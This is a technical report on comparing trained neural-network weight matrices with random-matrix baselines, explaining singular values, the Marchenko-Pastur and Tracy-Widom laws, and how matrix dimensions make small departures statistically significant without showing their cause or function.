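# Random-matrix baselines for neural network weights: how matrix dimension changes what a trained-versus-random comparison can show

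## What a trained-versus-random comparison measures

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Most of the computation in a layer is a single multiplication by a table of numbers called its weight matrix. If a layer takes in m numbers and puts out n, its weight matrix W has n rows and m columns, and the entry in row i and column j sets how strongly input j counts towards output i. Before training, software fills the matrix with random numbers. Training then adjusts them in small steps to reduce the network's errors. Each matrix in a trained network contains thousands or millions of numbers. Training has arranged some of them, but others may still be close to their random starting values.

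A common way to tell these apart is to compare the matrix with random matrices of the same size. *SETOL* (2025), a theory of deep learning, uses the comparison to judge how well a layer has trained. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) uses it to detect networks that have begun to overfit, that is, to fit their training examples at the expense of new ones. *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (Thamm, Staats and Rosenow, 2022) uses it to locate the learned information in a matrix, and *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) does the same for language models. *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices* (2022) and *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko–Pastur Distribution* (2026) use it to remove what looks like noise.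 *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026) applies it to attention, the part of a language model that determines which other words bear on the current one.

### Why the starting weights are random

If every weight in a layer started at the same value, every unit in the layer would compute the same output and receive the same update, so ordinary training would never make them differ. Dive into Deep Learning explains that the layer would then behave as if it had a single unit. Random starting values prevent this. They need not be independent of one another (some designers start from random matrices with perpendicular columns), but drawing each entry separately from the same normal distribution is the simplest method and a very common one.

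The spread of that bell curve, measured by its standard deviation s, also matters because each layer multiplies the signal passing through it. Dive into Deep Learning's *Numerical Stability and Initialization* shows that the signal shrinks or grows exponentially with depth unless every layer keeps the signal's variance roughly constant. Designers therefore often base s on the size of the layer. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) sets s to the number of inputs raised to the power −γ and varies γ; with 768 inputs and γ = ½, s is 0.036. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the initialization of the language model Arcee Trinity Large sets s to 0.5 divided by the square root of the model's width and discards any draw more than three standard deviations from zero.

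A single model can also use more than one starting scale. *Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack* (2026) describes the recipe for the smallest GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model with 12 blocks of layers. Most weights start with s = 0.02, but matrices that write into the running sum passed from block to block start with s smaller by a factor of √24, about 0.004. The two feed-forward matrices in each block have the same dimensions, transposed, but their starting scales differ almost fivefold, so "a random matrix of the same size" is an incomplete description without s.

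### Singular values and singular vectors

The entries of a matrix, read one at a time, reveal little about what it does. It helps more to look at how the matrix treats different inputs. Take

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and feed it the input (1, 1). The output is (4, 0). The input has length √2 and the output has length 4, so W has stretched it by a factor of 2√2, about 2.83. The input (1, −1) gives (0, −2), a stretch of √2, about 1.41. These two inputs are perpendicular to each other and so are their outputs, and every other input gets a stretch somewhere between 1.41 and 2.83.

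The two factors are the singular values of W. The input directions are its right singular vectors and the output directions its left singular vectors, all scaled to length one. Every matrix has such a set of directions, and the singular value decomposition writes the matrix in terms of them: W = U S Vᵀ, where the columns of V are the input directions, S holds the stretching factors, and the columns of U are the output directions. The squares of the singular values are the eigenvalues of W times its transpose (apart from extra zeros when W is not square). Here that product is easy to work out from the rows of W. The first row has squared length 8, the second has squared length 2, and the rows are perpendicular, so

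$$WW^{T} = \begin{pmatrix} 8 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the eigenvalues are 8 and 2, the squares of 2.83 and 1.41.

The same four numbers can also be arranged with first row (2, −1) and second row (1, 2). The rows are again perpendicular, but each has squared length 5, so both singular values are √5, about 2.24. The squared singular values add up to 10 in both matrices because their sum always equals the sum of the squared entries. The arrangement changes how this total divides among directions. If training makes many units respond to the same pattern in the input, the direction of that pattern takes a larger share and one singular value grows, a change that a histogram of the entries could miss.

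The full set of a matrix's singular values is its spectrum. By convention, n is the longer side of the matrix, m is the shorter, and c = m/n is the aspect ratio. Transposing a matrix doesn't change its singular values. When the entries are independent with equal variance and the matrix is large, the spectrum is close to the distribution given by the Marchenko-Pastur law. The singular vectors of a Gaussian matrix have no preferred direction, and the entries of each right singular vector approximately follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/√m. Training can disturb either pattern, so researchers can test trained weights for departures from both.

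### The four parts of a comparison

A trained-versus-random comparison consists of a trained matrix, a baseline, a statistic and a claim. The baseline, or null model, is a method for generating random matrices that show what the statistic would look like if the structure in question were absent. The statistic is the number or curve the researcher computes from both the trained and random matrices.

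Thamm and colleagues' main example is a trained 512 by 512 layer from a small network that sorts images into ten categories. Their baseline, which they call a "zero information hypothesis", is what random matrix theory predicts for a matrix of independent entries. They compute several statistics, including the shape of the spectrum and the gaps between neighbouring singular values. They also use a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to measure how much the distribution of each singular vector's entries differs from the expected bell curve. They claim that vectors that fail the test store learned information and the rest contain only noise.

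Changing any part of the comparison can change its result. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows this for the baseline, although it concerns a network's internal activity rather than its weights. Its experiment used probes, simple classifiers that read a property off a layer's activity, to tell positive from negative film reviews inside the language model BERT. The probes beat random guessing at every layer, with large effects, but no layer gave significantly better results than probes on 100 copies of BERT with randomized weights. Both comparisons are sound. Beating random guessing shows that a layer's activity carries some information about the reviews, which a random network can also pass along from the words. To show that training had added something, the probes would have to beat those on the randomized networks.

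A comparison can also fail because of the statistic it uses. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoders, tools that break a network's activity into components that people may be able to interpret. In many settings, the standard quality scores were similar for trained and random language models. A high score on such a measure is therefore weak evidence of learning, even when it is computed carefully.

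### z-score, p-value and effect size

Suppose the statistic is the largest singular value. A researcher draws 99 random matrices from the baseline, and their largest singular values average 2.00 with a standard deviation of 0.01. The trained matrix has 2.05. (These are round figures for the sake of the arithmetic.)

The z-score is the distance from the baseline's mean in baseline standard deviations: (2.05 − 2.00)/0.01 = 5.

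The p-value is the probability, if the baseline were true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. With simulated draws, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* estimates it as

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}$$

where B is the number of random draws and k counts those that match or exceed the observed value. Here none of the 99 does, so the estimate is 1/100 = 0.01. It cannot go lower without more draws. If the baseline values followed a bell curve, a z-score of 5 would correspond to a p-value of about 3 in 10 million, so the figure of 0.01 partly reflects how long the researcher let the computer run.

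The effect size is the departure in its own units: 0.05, or 2.5 percent of the baseline value.

If the standard deviation of the baseline were 0.10 and everything else stayed the same, the z-score would drop to 0.5 and the p-value would rise to about 0.3, which is not significant by the usual thresholds. The effect size would still be 2.5 percent, because only the precision of the baseline has changed. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) warns that any effect, however tiny, can give a small p-value if the measurement is precise enough. For weight matrices, much of that precision comes from the size of the matrix.

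Many fields report a standardized effect size, which divides the difference by a standard deviation. If that is the baseline's standard deviation, the effect size is the z-score under another name, and it grows as the baseline's spread shrinks. The z-score also doesn't measure how much the trained matrix would vary between training runs with different random starts, which takes several runs to estimate.

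### Three claims that need different evidence

*Random matrix theory analysis of neural network weight matrices* states the usual inference in one step: weights match the random predictions before training, so deviations afterwards indicate task-specific information. That step contains three claims:

- Departure: the matrix is not a draw from this baseline.
- Cause: training produced the difference.
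- Function: the difference matters for what the network does.

A small p-value is evidence that a trained matrix differs from the random baseline, but it doesn't identify which of the baseline's assumptions failed. A difference in scale alone can produce a small p-value. *Variance Control via Weight Rescaling in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that the standard deviation of the weights grows during training, and faster when it starts at 0.006 or 0.008 than at 0.02. A matrix whose weights have grown this way will fail a test against a baseline with the original standard deviation, even if its weight is spread over directions exactly as in a random matrix. Staats and colleagues avoid this by giving the baseline the variance of each trained matrix. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* instead estimates the noise level from the median squared singular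 value, and notes that its threshold is only approximate because trained weights are not Gaussian. Failing the test also doesn't establish what the matrix is made of. *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko–Pastur Distribution* describes the popular split into leftover noise and a simple learned part as a modelling device, and doesn't claim that real networks have this structure.

A weight matrix can also differ from the Gaussian baseline for reasons unrelated to training. A 1,000 by 1,000 Gaussian matrix has about 2,700 entries more than three standard deviations from zero, while a matrix initialized with the Arcee recipe has none. A test that counted extreme entries would therefore reject the Gaussian baseline before the first training step. The spectrum is far less sensitive to such a mismatch. Thamm and colleagues drew their starting weights from a uniform distribution and note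 that the singular values of the resulting matrices behave like those of a Gaussian matrix. The starting matrix, W₀, gives the clearest evidence of cause if it was saved. Thamm and colleagues suggest analysing the difference W − W₀, which removes the initial noise. Even that difference can reflect more than learning from data, because many training procedures include weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step regardless of the training examples.

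Finding out what a layer's weights do for the network requires an experiment on the network, because comparing them with random weights doesn't measure this. Consider a layer with no added constants whose output goes straight into a normalization step, which rescales it to a standard size. Training could double every weight in that layer, a very large departure from the random baseline, without changing the network's outputs. A layer can also affect accuracy when its weights look random. Thamm and colleagues trained one version of their image network so that its weights barely moved, and their tests found essentially only randomness in its 512 by 512 layer. When they put that layer's starting weights back, accuracy on new images fell from 50.4 to 42.3 percent. They take this as a sign that the layer held little information, which is fair, since most of the accuracy survived, but the tests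 did not detect what produced the eight-point difference. They also point out that if a network learns to copy another network whose weights are random, even a perfect copy will look random. So their reading of a passed test as "only noise" is too strong as a general rule. Wasserstein and Lazar similarly warn that a large p-value is not evidence that the null hypothesis is true.

Matrix size affects the three claims differently. Departure gets easier to show as matrices grow, because the statistics of the random draws vary less, until almost any trained matrix fails the test. Cause doesn't get easier to show, because a large matrix reveals a slightly wrong scale or a truncated normal distribution as readily as it reveals learning. A rejection alone is therefore weaker evidence about training than it would be for a small matrix. For function, the precision of an experiment like the one above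 depends mainly on the number of test images, which doesn't increase with matrix size.

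## Why the spectra of large Gaussian matrices hardly vary

How much random matrices vary from draw to draw depends only on the baseline, so a researcher can calculate it before looking at any trained network. Two independent 4,096 by 4,096 Gaussian matrices have about 17 million entries each and none in common, yet the histograms of their singular values look identical. Marchenko and Pastur derived the shape of that histogram in 1967. Later theorems give the size of the remaining differences, which depends on the statistic. An average over the whole spectrum varies much less than the largest singular value, and a few quantities keep varying however large the matrices are.

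### The Marchenko-Pastur law

Let the entries of W be independent with mean zero and standard deviation s. Divide each of the m eigenvalues of WᵀW (the squared singular values) by ns² and call the result x. If both sides grow while c = m/n stays fixed, the histogram of x approaches the density

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{2\pi c x}\sqrt{(b-x)(x-a)}, \qquad a = (1-\sqrt{c})^2, \quad b = (1+\sqrt{c})^2$$

between a and b, and zero elsewhere. This is the form that Rudelson and Vershynin (2010), in *Non-asymptotic theory of random matrices*, use for Gaussian entries. Taking square roots and undoing the division puts the edges of the bulk for the singular values at

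$$s\sqrt{n}\,(1-\sqrt{c}) \quad\text{and}\quad s\sqrt{n}\,(1+\sqrt{c}).$$

The density of the singular values themselves, in units of s√n, is

$$g(y) = \frac{1}{\pi c y}\sqrt{(b-y^2)(y^2-a)}.$$

Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi (2025), in *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices*, fit this version to trained layers. For a square matrix, this version reduces to (1/π)√(4 − y²), which is a quarter circle when the axes are suitably scaled. Martin and Mahoney (2018), in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, plotted the singular values of a 512 by 512 layer before and after training on small images. The values formed the quarter circle before training. Afterwards, most still formed a quarter circle of about the same width, but several lay well beyond its edge.

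### Where the shape comes from

The first two moments of x, its average and the average of its square, explain most of what follows and can be derived in a few lines. We set s = 1.

The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the squared entries, so the average of x is the average of nm independent squared entries. Each is the square of a standard normal number, which has expected value 1 and variance 2. The average of x therefore has expected value 1 and standard deviation √(2/(nm)).

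For the second moment, note that the squared eigenvalues add up to the sum of the squared entries of WᵀW. The entry in row j and column k of that product is the dot product of columns j and k of W. When j = k, this is the squared length of a column, whose square averages n² + 2n. When j and k differ, the dot product is a sum of n independent terms with mean zero and variance 1, so its square averages n. There are m entries of the first sort and m(m − 1) of the other. Dividing the total by mn² gives

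$$\frac{(n^2 + 2n) + (m-1)\,n}{n^2} = 1 + c + \frac{1}{n}.$$

In a large matrix, the values of x have mean 1, variance c and standard deviation √c. If all the columns were exactly perpendicular and equally long, every singular value would be the same. The variance comes from the dot products between different columns. Any two columns are nearly perpendicular, but each overlaps slightly with m − 1 others, and these overlaps add up.

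The same calculation explains why one draw looks like the next. A square matrix of side 4,096 has about 8.4 million pairs of columns, and each pair contributes one squared dot product to the second moment. Contributions from pairs with no column in common are independent, and those from pairs that share a column have a correlation of only about 1/n, so the variations average out almost completely. Higher moments are sums over longer chains of columns and average out for the same reason. Together the moments determine the shape of the histogram, so it also varies little between draws.

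### Three effects that share a name

Researchers use "concentration" for three different changes in a random spectrum. The table uses four matrix shapes to show how they differ. Splitting a language model's attention weights into parts 64 columns wide produces matrices like the two thin ones.

| Shape | c | Bulk in units of s√n | Bulk in units of s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 16 |
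| 4096 × 4096 | 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 128 |
| 768 × 64 | 0.083 | 0.71 to 1.29 | 19.7 to 35.7 |
| 4096 × 64 | 0.016 | 0.875 to 1.125 | 56 to 72 |

Enlarging a Gaussian matrix from 64 by 64 to 4,096 by 4,096 leaves its aspect ratio c at 1. In units of s√n, the bulk still runs from 0 to 2, and half of the singular values still lie below about 0.81. The histogram does not narrow in these units, but the histograms of different random matrices become more alike as the matrices grow. In the rest of this report, "vary" refers to this difference between matrices.

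Going from a 64 by 64 matrix to a 4,096 by 64 one lowers c, and the bulk of the spectrum narrows toward a single value. Random columns with thousands of entries are nearly orthogonal, and when there are only 64 of them, the matrix stretches every input direction by nearly the same factor. In *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias*, Hu, Goel and colleagues (2025) show the effect with two random matrices whose spectra differ in width only because their shapes differ. They argue that it distorts the exponents that some researchers fit to trained spectra.

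If the standard deviation s of the entries stays fixed while the matrix grows, the spectrum widens in proportion to √n. With s = 0.02, the largest singular value of a random square matrix is about 0.32 for a 64 × 64 matrix and 2.56 for a 4,096 × 4,096 one. Initializing the weights with s proportional to 1/√n cancels this growth.

The effect of lengthening a matrix is easier to see in units of s. The bulk is centred at √n and has width 2√m, so its width depends only on the shorter side. Every 64-column matrix in the table has a bulk 16 units wide. Adding rows moves the bulk away from zero without changing its width, so it becomes narrower only relative to its distance from zero.

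The most important confusion in practice is between the width of a histogram and the variation between draws. A narrow histogram for a 4,096 by 64 matrix shows only that the singular values within that matrix are similar. Determining whether a second random matrix would give the same histogram requires another draw or a theorem.

### Where the spectral peak lies

Setting the derivative of each density to zero gives short formulas for its highest point. For the singular values the peak is at

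$$y = \sqrt{1-c}$$

in units of s√n, and for the eigenvalues it is at

$$x = \frac{(1-c)^2}{1+c}$$

in units of ns².

For a square matrix, the singular value density and the eigenvalue density both peak at zero. The singular value density is a quarter circle, which is flat at its peak, with height 2/π. The eigenvalue density rises without limit as x approaches zero, because squaring packs the small singular values into an even smaller interval. Martin and Mahoney recommend plotting singular values for square matrices because the eigenvalue histogram is so sharply peaked.

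For the 768 by 64 matrix, the singular values peak at 0.957 and the eigenvalues at 0.776. The square root of 0.776 is 0.881, so the two peaks don't correspond to the same singular value. Squaring stretches the scale unevenly, which moves the peak. For the 4,096 by 64 matrix, the peaks are at 0.992 and 0.954, and the square root of 0.954 is 0.977, so the gap has nearly closed. The height of the singular-value peak is 2/(π√c), which is 0.64 for a square matrix and 5.1 for the 4,096 by 64 matrix. A taller peak in a histogram of trained weights can therefore result from a thinner matrix alone.

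None of these peaks is near the largest singular value, which lies at the upper edge. Training can push one singular value far beyond that edge without moving the peak.

### How fast averages over the spectrum settle

Many common statistics are averages of some function of each eigenvalue, such as the mean eigenvalue or the mean squared eigenvalue. Others combine two such averages.

Bai and Silverstein (2004), in *CLT for linear spectral statistics of large-dimensional sample covariance matrices*, proved a central limit theorem for these averages. They sum f(x) over all the eigenvalues and subtract the value that the Marchenko-Pastur law gives for a matrix of that shape. As the matrix grows, this difference approaches a normal distribution with a fixed spread. The average is the sum divided by m, so its spread shrinks as 1/m, or equivalently as 1/n at a fixed shape. The theorem requires real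 entries with the same fourth moment as a Gaussian (or a matching condition for complex entries) and a function f that is analytic on an interval containing the bulk.

A rate of 1/n is faster than independent eigenvalues would give. If the eigenvalues of a square matrix of side 4,096 were independent draws from the Marchenko-Pastur density, their average would vary by 1/√4096, or 1.6 percent. It actually varies by √(2/(nm)), or 0.035 percent, which is about 45 times smaller.

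The difference arises because eigenvalues repel one another. In a random matrix, the probability of finding two eigenvalues close together falls to zero as the distance between them shrinks, so they spread out more evenly than independent points would. Aarts, Lucini and Park (2024) show in *Stochastic weight matrix dynamics during learning and Dyson Brownian motion* that the random part of training updates produces the same repulsion. They trained 7,500 copies of a small generative network to reproduce a target in which most eigenvalues came in equal pairs. The learned eigenvalues split apart, and the gaps followed the distribution that random matrix theory gives for repelling eigenvalues.

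The participation ratio illustrates the 1/n rate. It is the square of the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares, and researchers use it to count the directions that carry most of a matrix's weight. The two moments above give a value of m/(1 + c) for a random matrix, or m/2 for a square one. Bai and Silverstein's explicit formulas for powers of the eigenvalues give a standard deviation of 2c/(1 + c)², which is 0.5 for a square matrix of any size. So a random 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has a participation ratio of about 2,048, give or take 0.5.

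The fast settling of the spectrum is useful only if the researcher uses the right mean. Bai and Silverstein illustrate this with the sum of the logarithms of the eigenvalues. Classical statistics treats the shorter side as fixed and lets the longer one grow, so every eigenvalue approaches 1 and its logarithm approaches 0. For a 4,096 by 2,048 matrix, the classical formula gives the sum a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Bai and Silverstein's formulas give a mean of about −629 and a standard deviation of about 1.2. The classical standard deviation is nearly right, but the classical mean is so far off that a test based on it would reject every random matrix.

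Bai and Silverstein's theorem assumes that c converges to a positive value. *CLT for linear spectral statistics of normalized sample covariance matrices* (2015) proves a central limit theorem for the case in which one side becomes infinitely longer than the other, under conditions on the fourth moment. Bai and Silverstein's theorem also excludes functions with a jump, such as the share of eigenvalues above a threshold, so it doesn't cover histograms, which are made up of such shares. The convergence rates that Nishikawa and colleagues quote for the whole spectral distribution are much slower. They are n^(−1/4) when c is well below 1 and n^(−5/48) when it is close to 1. These are guaranteed rates, so the distribution may well converge faster.

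### How much the largest singular value varies

The largest singular value depends on one end of the spectrum, so averaging reduces its variation less. A rough argument gives the rate at which this variation shrinks as n grows. Near the upper edge b, the density falls to zero like the square root of the distance to the edge, so the expected number of eigenvalues within a distance d of the edge is proportional to n times d to the power 3/2. This number equals 1 when d is proportional to n to the power −2/3, which is the distance from the edge at which the largest eigenvalue should appear.

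Johnstone made this exact in 2001. Ma (2012), in *Accuracy of the Tracy-Widom limits for the extreme eigenvalues*, restates his theorem and improves its constants. For s = 1, the largest eigenvalue of WᵀW behaves like A + BT, where

$$A = \left(\sqrt{n-\tfrac12}+\sqrt{m-\tfrac12}\right)^2, \qquad B = \left(\sqrt{n-\tfrac12}+\sqrt{m-\tfrac12}\right)\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-\frac12}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{m-\frac12}}\right)^{1/3}$$

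and T follows the Tracy-Widom distribution, a lopsided bell curve with mean −1.21 and standard deviation 1.27.

For a 64 by 64 matrix, these formulas give A = 254 and B = 10.05, so the largest eigenvalue has a mean of about 242 and a standard deviation of 12.7, or 5.3 percent of the mean. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, A is 16,382 and B is 40.3, which gives a mean of 16,333 and a standard deviation of 51, or 0.31 percent of the mean. The standard deviation grows by a factor of 4 while the mean grows by a factor of 68. In units of ns², where the edge is at 4, the largest eigenvalue falls between 3.47 and 4.12 in ninety percent of random draws at the smaller size, and between 3.97 and 4.01 at the larger.

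How sharply the bulk of a random matrix's spectrum ends depends mainly on the matrix's shorter side. The largest eigenvalue varies by 5.3 percent at 64 by 64 and by 0.93 percent at 4,096 by 64, but most of that improvement comes from the bulk moving outward. Measured against the width of the bulk, the largest singular value varies by 2.6 percent at 64 by 64, 2.1 percent at 4,096 by 64 and 0.16 percent at 4,096 by 4,096.

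The approximation is also good for small matrices, at least in the upper tail, which matters when looking for unusually large singular values. Ma drew 40,000 random matrices at each of several sizes and checked how many fell below the predicted 95th percentile. The share was 95.3 percent at 2 by 2 and 95.1 percent at 100 by 100. The lower tail needs larger matrices for the approximation to be accurate. At 25 by 25, only 0.3 percent of draws fell below the predicted first percentile. Ma's constants make the approximation noticeably more accurate for thin matrices. At 1,000 by 10, 50.4 percent of draws fell below the predicted median with Ma's constants, compared with 57.1 percent with Johnstone's original ones.

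A single trained copy of a weight matrix is enough to apply this theory to a network, because the theorem supplies the distribution for random matrices and a test only has to compare one trained value with it. Martin and Mahoney doubt that the theory can be applied, since training normally yields only one copy of each matrix. They also estimate that, for layers with a shorter side of at least 400, the largest eigenvalue of a random matrix differs from the edge by at most about 0.02. Ma's constants give a standard deviation of 0.06 for a 400 by 400 matrix with mean eigenvalue 1, so the estimate is too small for square layers of that size.

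The edge is also an unsafe threshold for calling a singular value an outlier, because about one in six large Gaussian matrices has an eigenvalue beyond it. Nishikawa and colleagues therefore use a higher threshold, which a purely random layer exceeds about one time in ten with their settings. For a 512 by 512 matrix, this raises the threshold for the squared singular value only from 4 to 4.018.

### A guarantee at every size

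The Tracy-Widom result describes a limit, and a researcher may want a statement that holds exactly for the matrix at hand. Gaussian entries allow one. *Introduction to the non-asymptotic analysis of random matrices* (2010) gives Gordon's theorem, by which the expected largest singular value is never above s(√n + √m) and the expected smallest is never below s(√n − √m). Davidson and Szarek's bound adds the variation around these values. For any t ≥ 0, all the singular values lie between

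$$s(\sqrt{n}-\sqrt{m}-t) \quad\text{and}\quad s(\sqrt{n}+\sqrt{m}+t)$$

with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−t²/2).

That probability does not depend on the matrix's dimensions. Rudelson and Vershynin trace this to the fact that changing a matrix's entries by a total distance d (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) changes its largest singular value by at most d. Any function of independent Gaussian numbers with this property very likely stays within a few multiples of s, the numbers' standard deviation, of its average, however many numbers it depends on. Since the largest singular value grows as √n, this variation becomes negligible relative to it as n increases.

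The bound is valid but loose. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with s = 1, it guarantees with 99 percent probability that no singular value exceeds 131.3. By the Tracy-Widom approximation, 99 percent of draws stay below 128.3. Rudelson and Vershynin point out that the bound gives no information for t below 1. They explain the mismatch by two mechanisms. A very large excess usually comes from one extremely large entry, and the bound is about right in that case. Small excesses depend on the whole matrix and follow the Tracy-Widom law.

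### Quantities that never settle

The smallest singular value of a square matrix, by contrast, varies a lot relative to its size. It is typically about 0.66s/√n, and its standard deviation is about 78 percent of that at every large size. The lower edge of the spectrum is at zero, and singular values cannot be negative, so the smallest can only lie above that edge. Rudelson and Vershynin note that the usual prediction, √n − √m, is useless here because it gives zero. Thin matrices, which have one side clearly longer than the other, don't have this problem. Ma shows that the logarithm of their smallest eigenvalue follows a mirror image of the Tracy-Widom law.

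The gaps between neighbouring eigenvalues also keep varying relative to their average size. They shrink as the matrix grows, but their distribution relative to the average gap stays the same, with a standard deviation of about half the average.

The table gives the standard deviation between draws as a percentage of the mean, for square Gaussian matrices. The last two rows are limits for large matrices.

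| Statistic | 64 × 64 | 4096 × 4096 | Falls as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average eigenvalue | 2.2 | 0.035 | 1/n |
| Participation ratio | 1.6 | 0.024 | 1/n |
| Largest eigenvalue | 5.3 | 0.31 | n^(−2/3) |
| Largest singular value | 2.6 | 0.16 | n^(−2/3) |
| One gap between neighbours | about 50 | about 50 | does not fall |
| Smallest singular value | about 78 | about 78 | does not fall |

A researcher can learn almost nothing from a single gap between neighbouring singular values, but a large matrix has thousands of these gaps, so the researcher can compare their distribution with the theoretical one. Thamm and colleagues use this comparison in their test.

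### Entries that are not Gaussian

Initial weights are often drawn from uniform or truncated distributions, and the Marchenko-Pastur law still applies to them. Rudelson and Vershynin state that it holds for independent entries from any distribution with mean zero and finite variance. Mathematicians call this universality, a matrix version of the central limit theorem, which says that sums of many independent numbers are approximately normal even when the numbers themselves are not.

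The second moment shows why it works. Let κ be the average fourth power of an entry divided by s⁴, which is 3 for a Gaussian entry and 1.8 for a uniform one. Repeating the earlier calculation gives

$$1 + c + \frac{\kappa - 2}{n}.$$

The dot products between different columns involve only the variance of the entries. The fourth moment of the entries enters only through the squared lengths of the columns, and its contribution vanishes as n grows. For a square matrix of side 4,096, switching from Gaussian to uniform entries lowers the spectrum's second moment, which is about 2, by 0.0003. That is about a fifth of the standard deviation between draws, too small to detect in one matrix.

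The fluctuations depend more on the distribution of the entries than the shape does. *Gaussian fluctuations for linear spectral statistics of large random covariance matrices* (2013) extends Bai and Silverstein's theorem to entries with a non-Gaussian fourth moment and finds that extra terms appear. The standard deviation of the average eigenvalue, for example, is √((κ − 1)/(nm)), which is 37 percent smaller for uniform entries than for Gaussian ones. A researcher who tests a network with uniform starting weights against Gaussian matrices would therefore use the right histogram but the wrong standard deviation for this statistic. Simulating uniform matrices avoids the error. By contrast, the largest singular value follows the same Tracy-Widom law for Gaussian entries and for all bounded ones, though the version that Rudelson and Vershynin give requires c to stay below 1.

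Very heavy-tailed entries are an exception, because a single entry can be large enough to affect the largest singular value. A matrix's largest singular value is always at least as large as its largest entry. If the chance that an entry exceeds t falls as t to the power −k, the largest of the n² entries in a square matrix grows roughly as n to the power 2/k, while the edge of the bulk grows as √n. For k below 4, the largest entry therefore exceeds the edge once n is large enough. This matches a theorem of Bai and Yin, which Rudelson and Vershynin cite. It states that the largest singular value converges to the edge if the fourth moment is finite, and that otherwise its ratio to √n is unbounded.

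With k between 2 and 4, the variance is still finite, so the bulk should still follow the Marchenko-Pastur law. Martin and Mahoney's table of heavy-tailed matrices lists a power law as the limit in this range, which conflicts with universality. Finite matrix size explains part of the disagreement. With k = 3, the number of entries larger than √n grows roughly as √n, so a matrix of side 4,096 might have about 64 of them. A histogram of its eigenvalues would have a long tail, even though the share of eigenvalues in that tail falls towards zero as the matrix grows. Martin and Mahoney describe very large finite-size effects and a vanishing density in the tail, so their description can fit real layers even though the stated limit is wrong. When k is below 2, the variance is infinite, s is undefined, and the whole spectrum becomes heavy-tailed.

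Universality also depends on the entries being independent. Some networks are initialized with large random orthogonal matrices, which are square and have perpendicular columns of length one. A histogram of the entries of such an n × n matrix is very close to a bell curve with standard deviation 1/√n, but all of its singular values equal 1. In a Gaussian matrix with the same standard deviation, they would be spread between 0 and 2.

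## How tiny departures become significant in large matrices

The standard deviation of an average over the spectrum of an n by n random matrix shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so a departure of fixed size gives a z-score that grows in proportion to n. A difference too small to detect in a 64 by 64 matrix can therefore be highly significant in a 4,096 by 4,096 one.

### Rows that differ by ten percent

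Suppose half the rows of an n × n Gaussian matrix, chosen at random, have entries with standard deviation 0.9, and the other half have entries with standard deviation 1.1. All the entries are still independent with mean zero, and on average the matrix stretches every input direction equally.

A suitable statistic is the normalised second moment of the eigenvalues, R, which is the average squared eigenvalue divided by the square of the average eigenvalue. For a square matrix, R equals n divided by the participation ratio. Multiplying the matrix by a constant doesn't change R.

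The earlier calculation of the second moment carries over, with rows in place of columns. If row i has variance vᵢ, its squared dot product with itself averages about n²vᵢ², and its squared dot product with another row k averages nvᵢvₖ. Adding these up and dividing by the squared average eigenvalue gives, for large n,

$$R \approx 1 + \frac{\text{average of } v^2}{(\text{average of } v)^2} = 2 + \frac{\text{variance of } v}{(\text{average of } v)^2}.$$

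R is 2 when all rows have the same variance. In the example, the row variances are 0.81 and 1.21, with an average of 1.01 and a standard deviation of 0.20, so R is 2 + (0.20/1.01)², or about 2.039. This shift of 0.039 is the same at every matrix size n, but the standard deviation of R under the baseline is about 2/n, so the z-score is about 0.0196n.

| Side n | Baseline standard deviation of R | Shift in R | z-score | Row difference that gives z = 3 |
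|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.031 | 0.039 | 1.3 | ±16% |
| 512 | 0.0039 | 0.039 | 10 | ±5.4% |
| 4096 | 0.00049 | 0.039 | 80 | ±1.9% |

At n = 64, a test at the 5 percent level would detect this difference only about one time in three. At n = 4,096, the participation ratio falls by 2 percent, from about 2,048 to 2,009, but the random value varies by only about 0.5 from draw to draw. As the last column shows, row scales that vary by just 2 percent are enough to fail the test at this size.

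### The sphericity test

Statisticians have used this statistic for decades under another name. Suppose a researcher records p variables in each of n observations and wants to know whether the variables are uncorrelated and equally variable. This hypothesis is called sphericity, because a cloud of such data points is equally wide in every direction. John's test of 1971 uses a statistic U, which equals R − 1 when R comes from the covariance matrix of the data. As *Asymptotic power of sphericity tests for high-dimensional data* (2013) states it, the test rejects sphericity when

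$$\tfrac{1}{2}(nU - p - 1)$$

exceeds the chosen quantile of the standard normal distribution, so the test statistic is a z-score.

John's theory assumed many observations of a few variables. In *Some hypothesis tests for the covariance matrix when the dimension is large*, Ledoit and Wolf (2002) proved that when the numbers of observations and variables are both large, nU − p approaches a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 4, which gives U the standard deviation of 2/n used above. If the true variances differ, U converges to a higher value, and the probability of detecting the difference approaches 1 as the matrix grows.

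In simulations, Ledoit and Wolf gave half of the variables a variance of 1 and the other half 0.5, and tested at the 5 percent level in 10,000 random data sets of each size. With equal numbers of variables and observations, the test detected this same difference in 20 percent of data sets with 16 of each, 50 percent with 32, 95 percent with 64 and essentially all with 128.

In the example, each row of the weight matrix is treated as a variable and each column as an observation, so the number of observations is the length of a row. Ledoit and Wolf found that power depends mainly on this number. A 4,096 by 64 matrix with the same row differences has only 64 observations per row, so its z-score is only 1.3 despite its 262,144 entries. If the columns differed in scale instead, they would be the variables, with 4,096 observations each, and the z-score would be 80.

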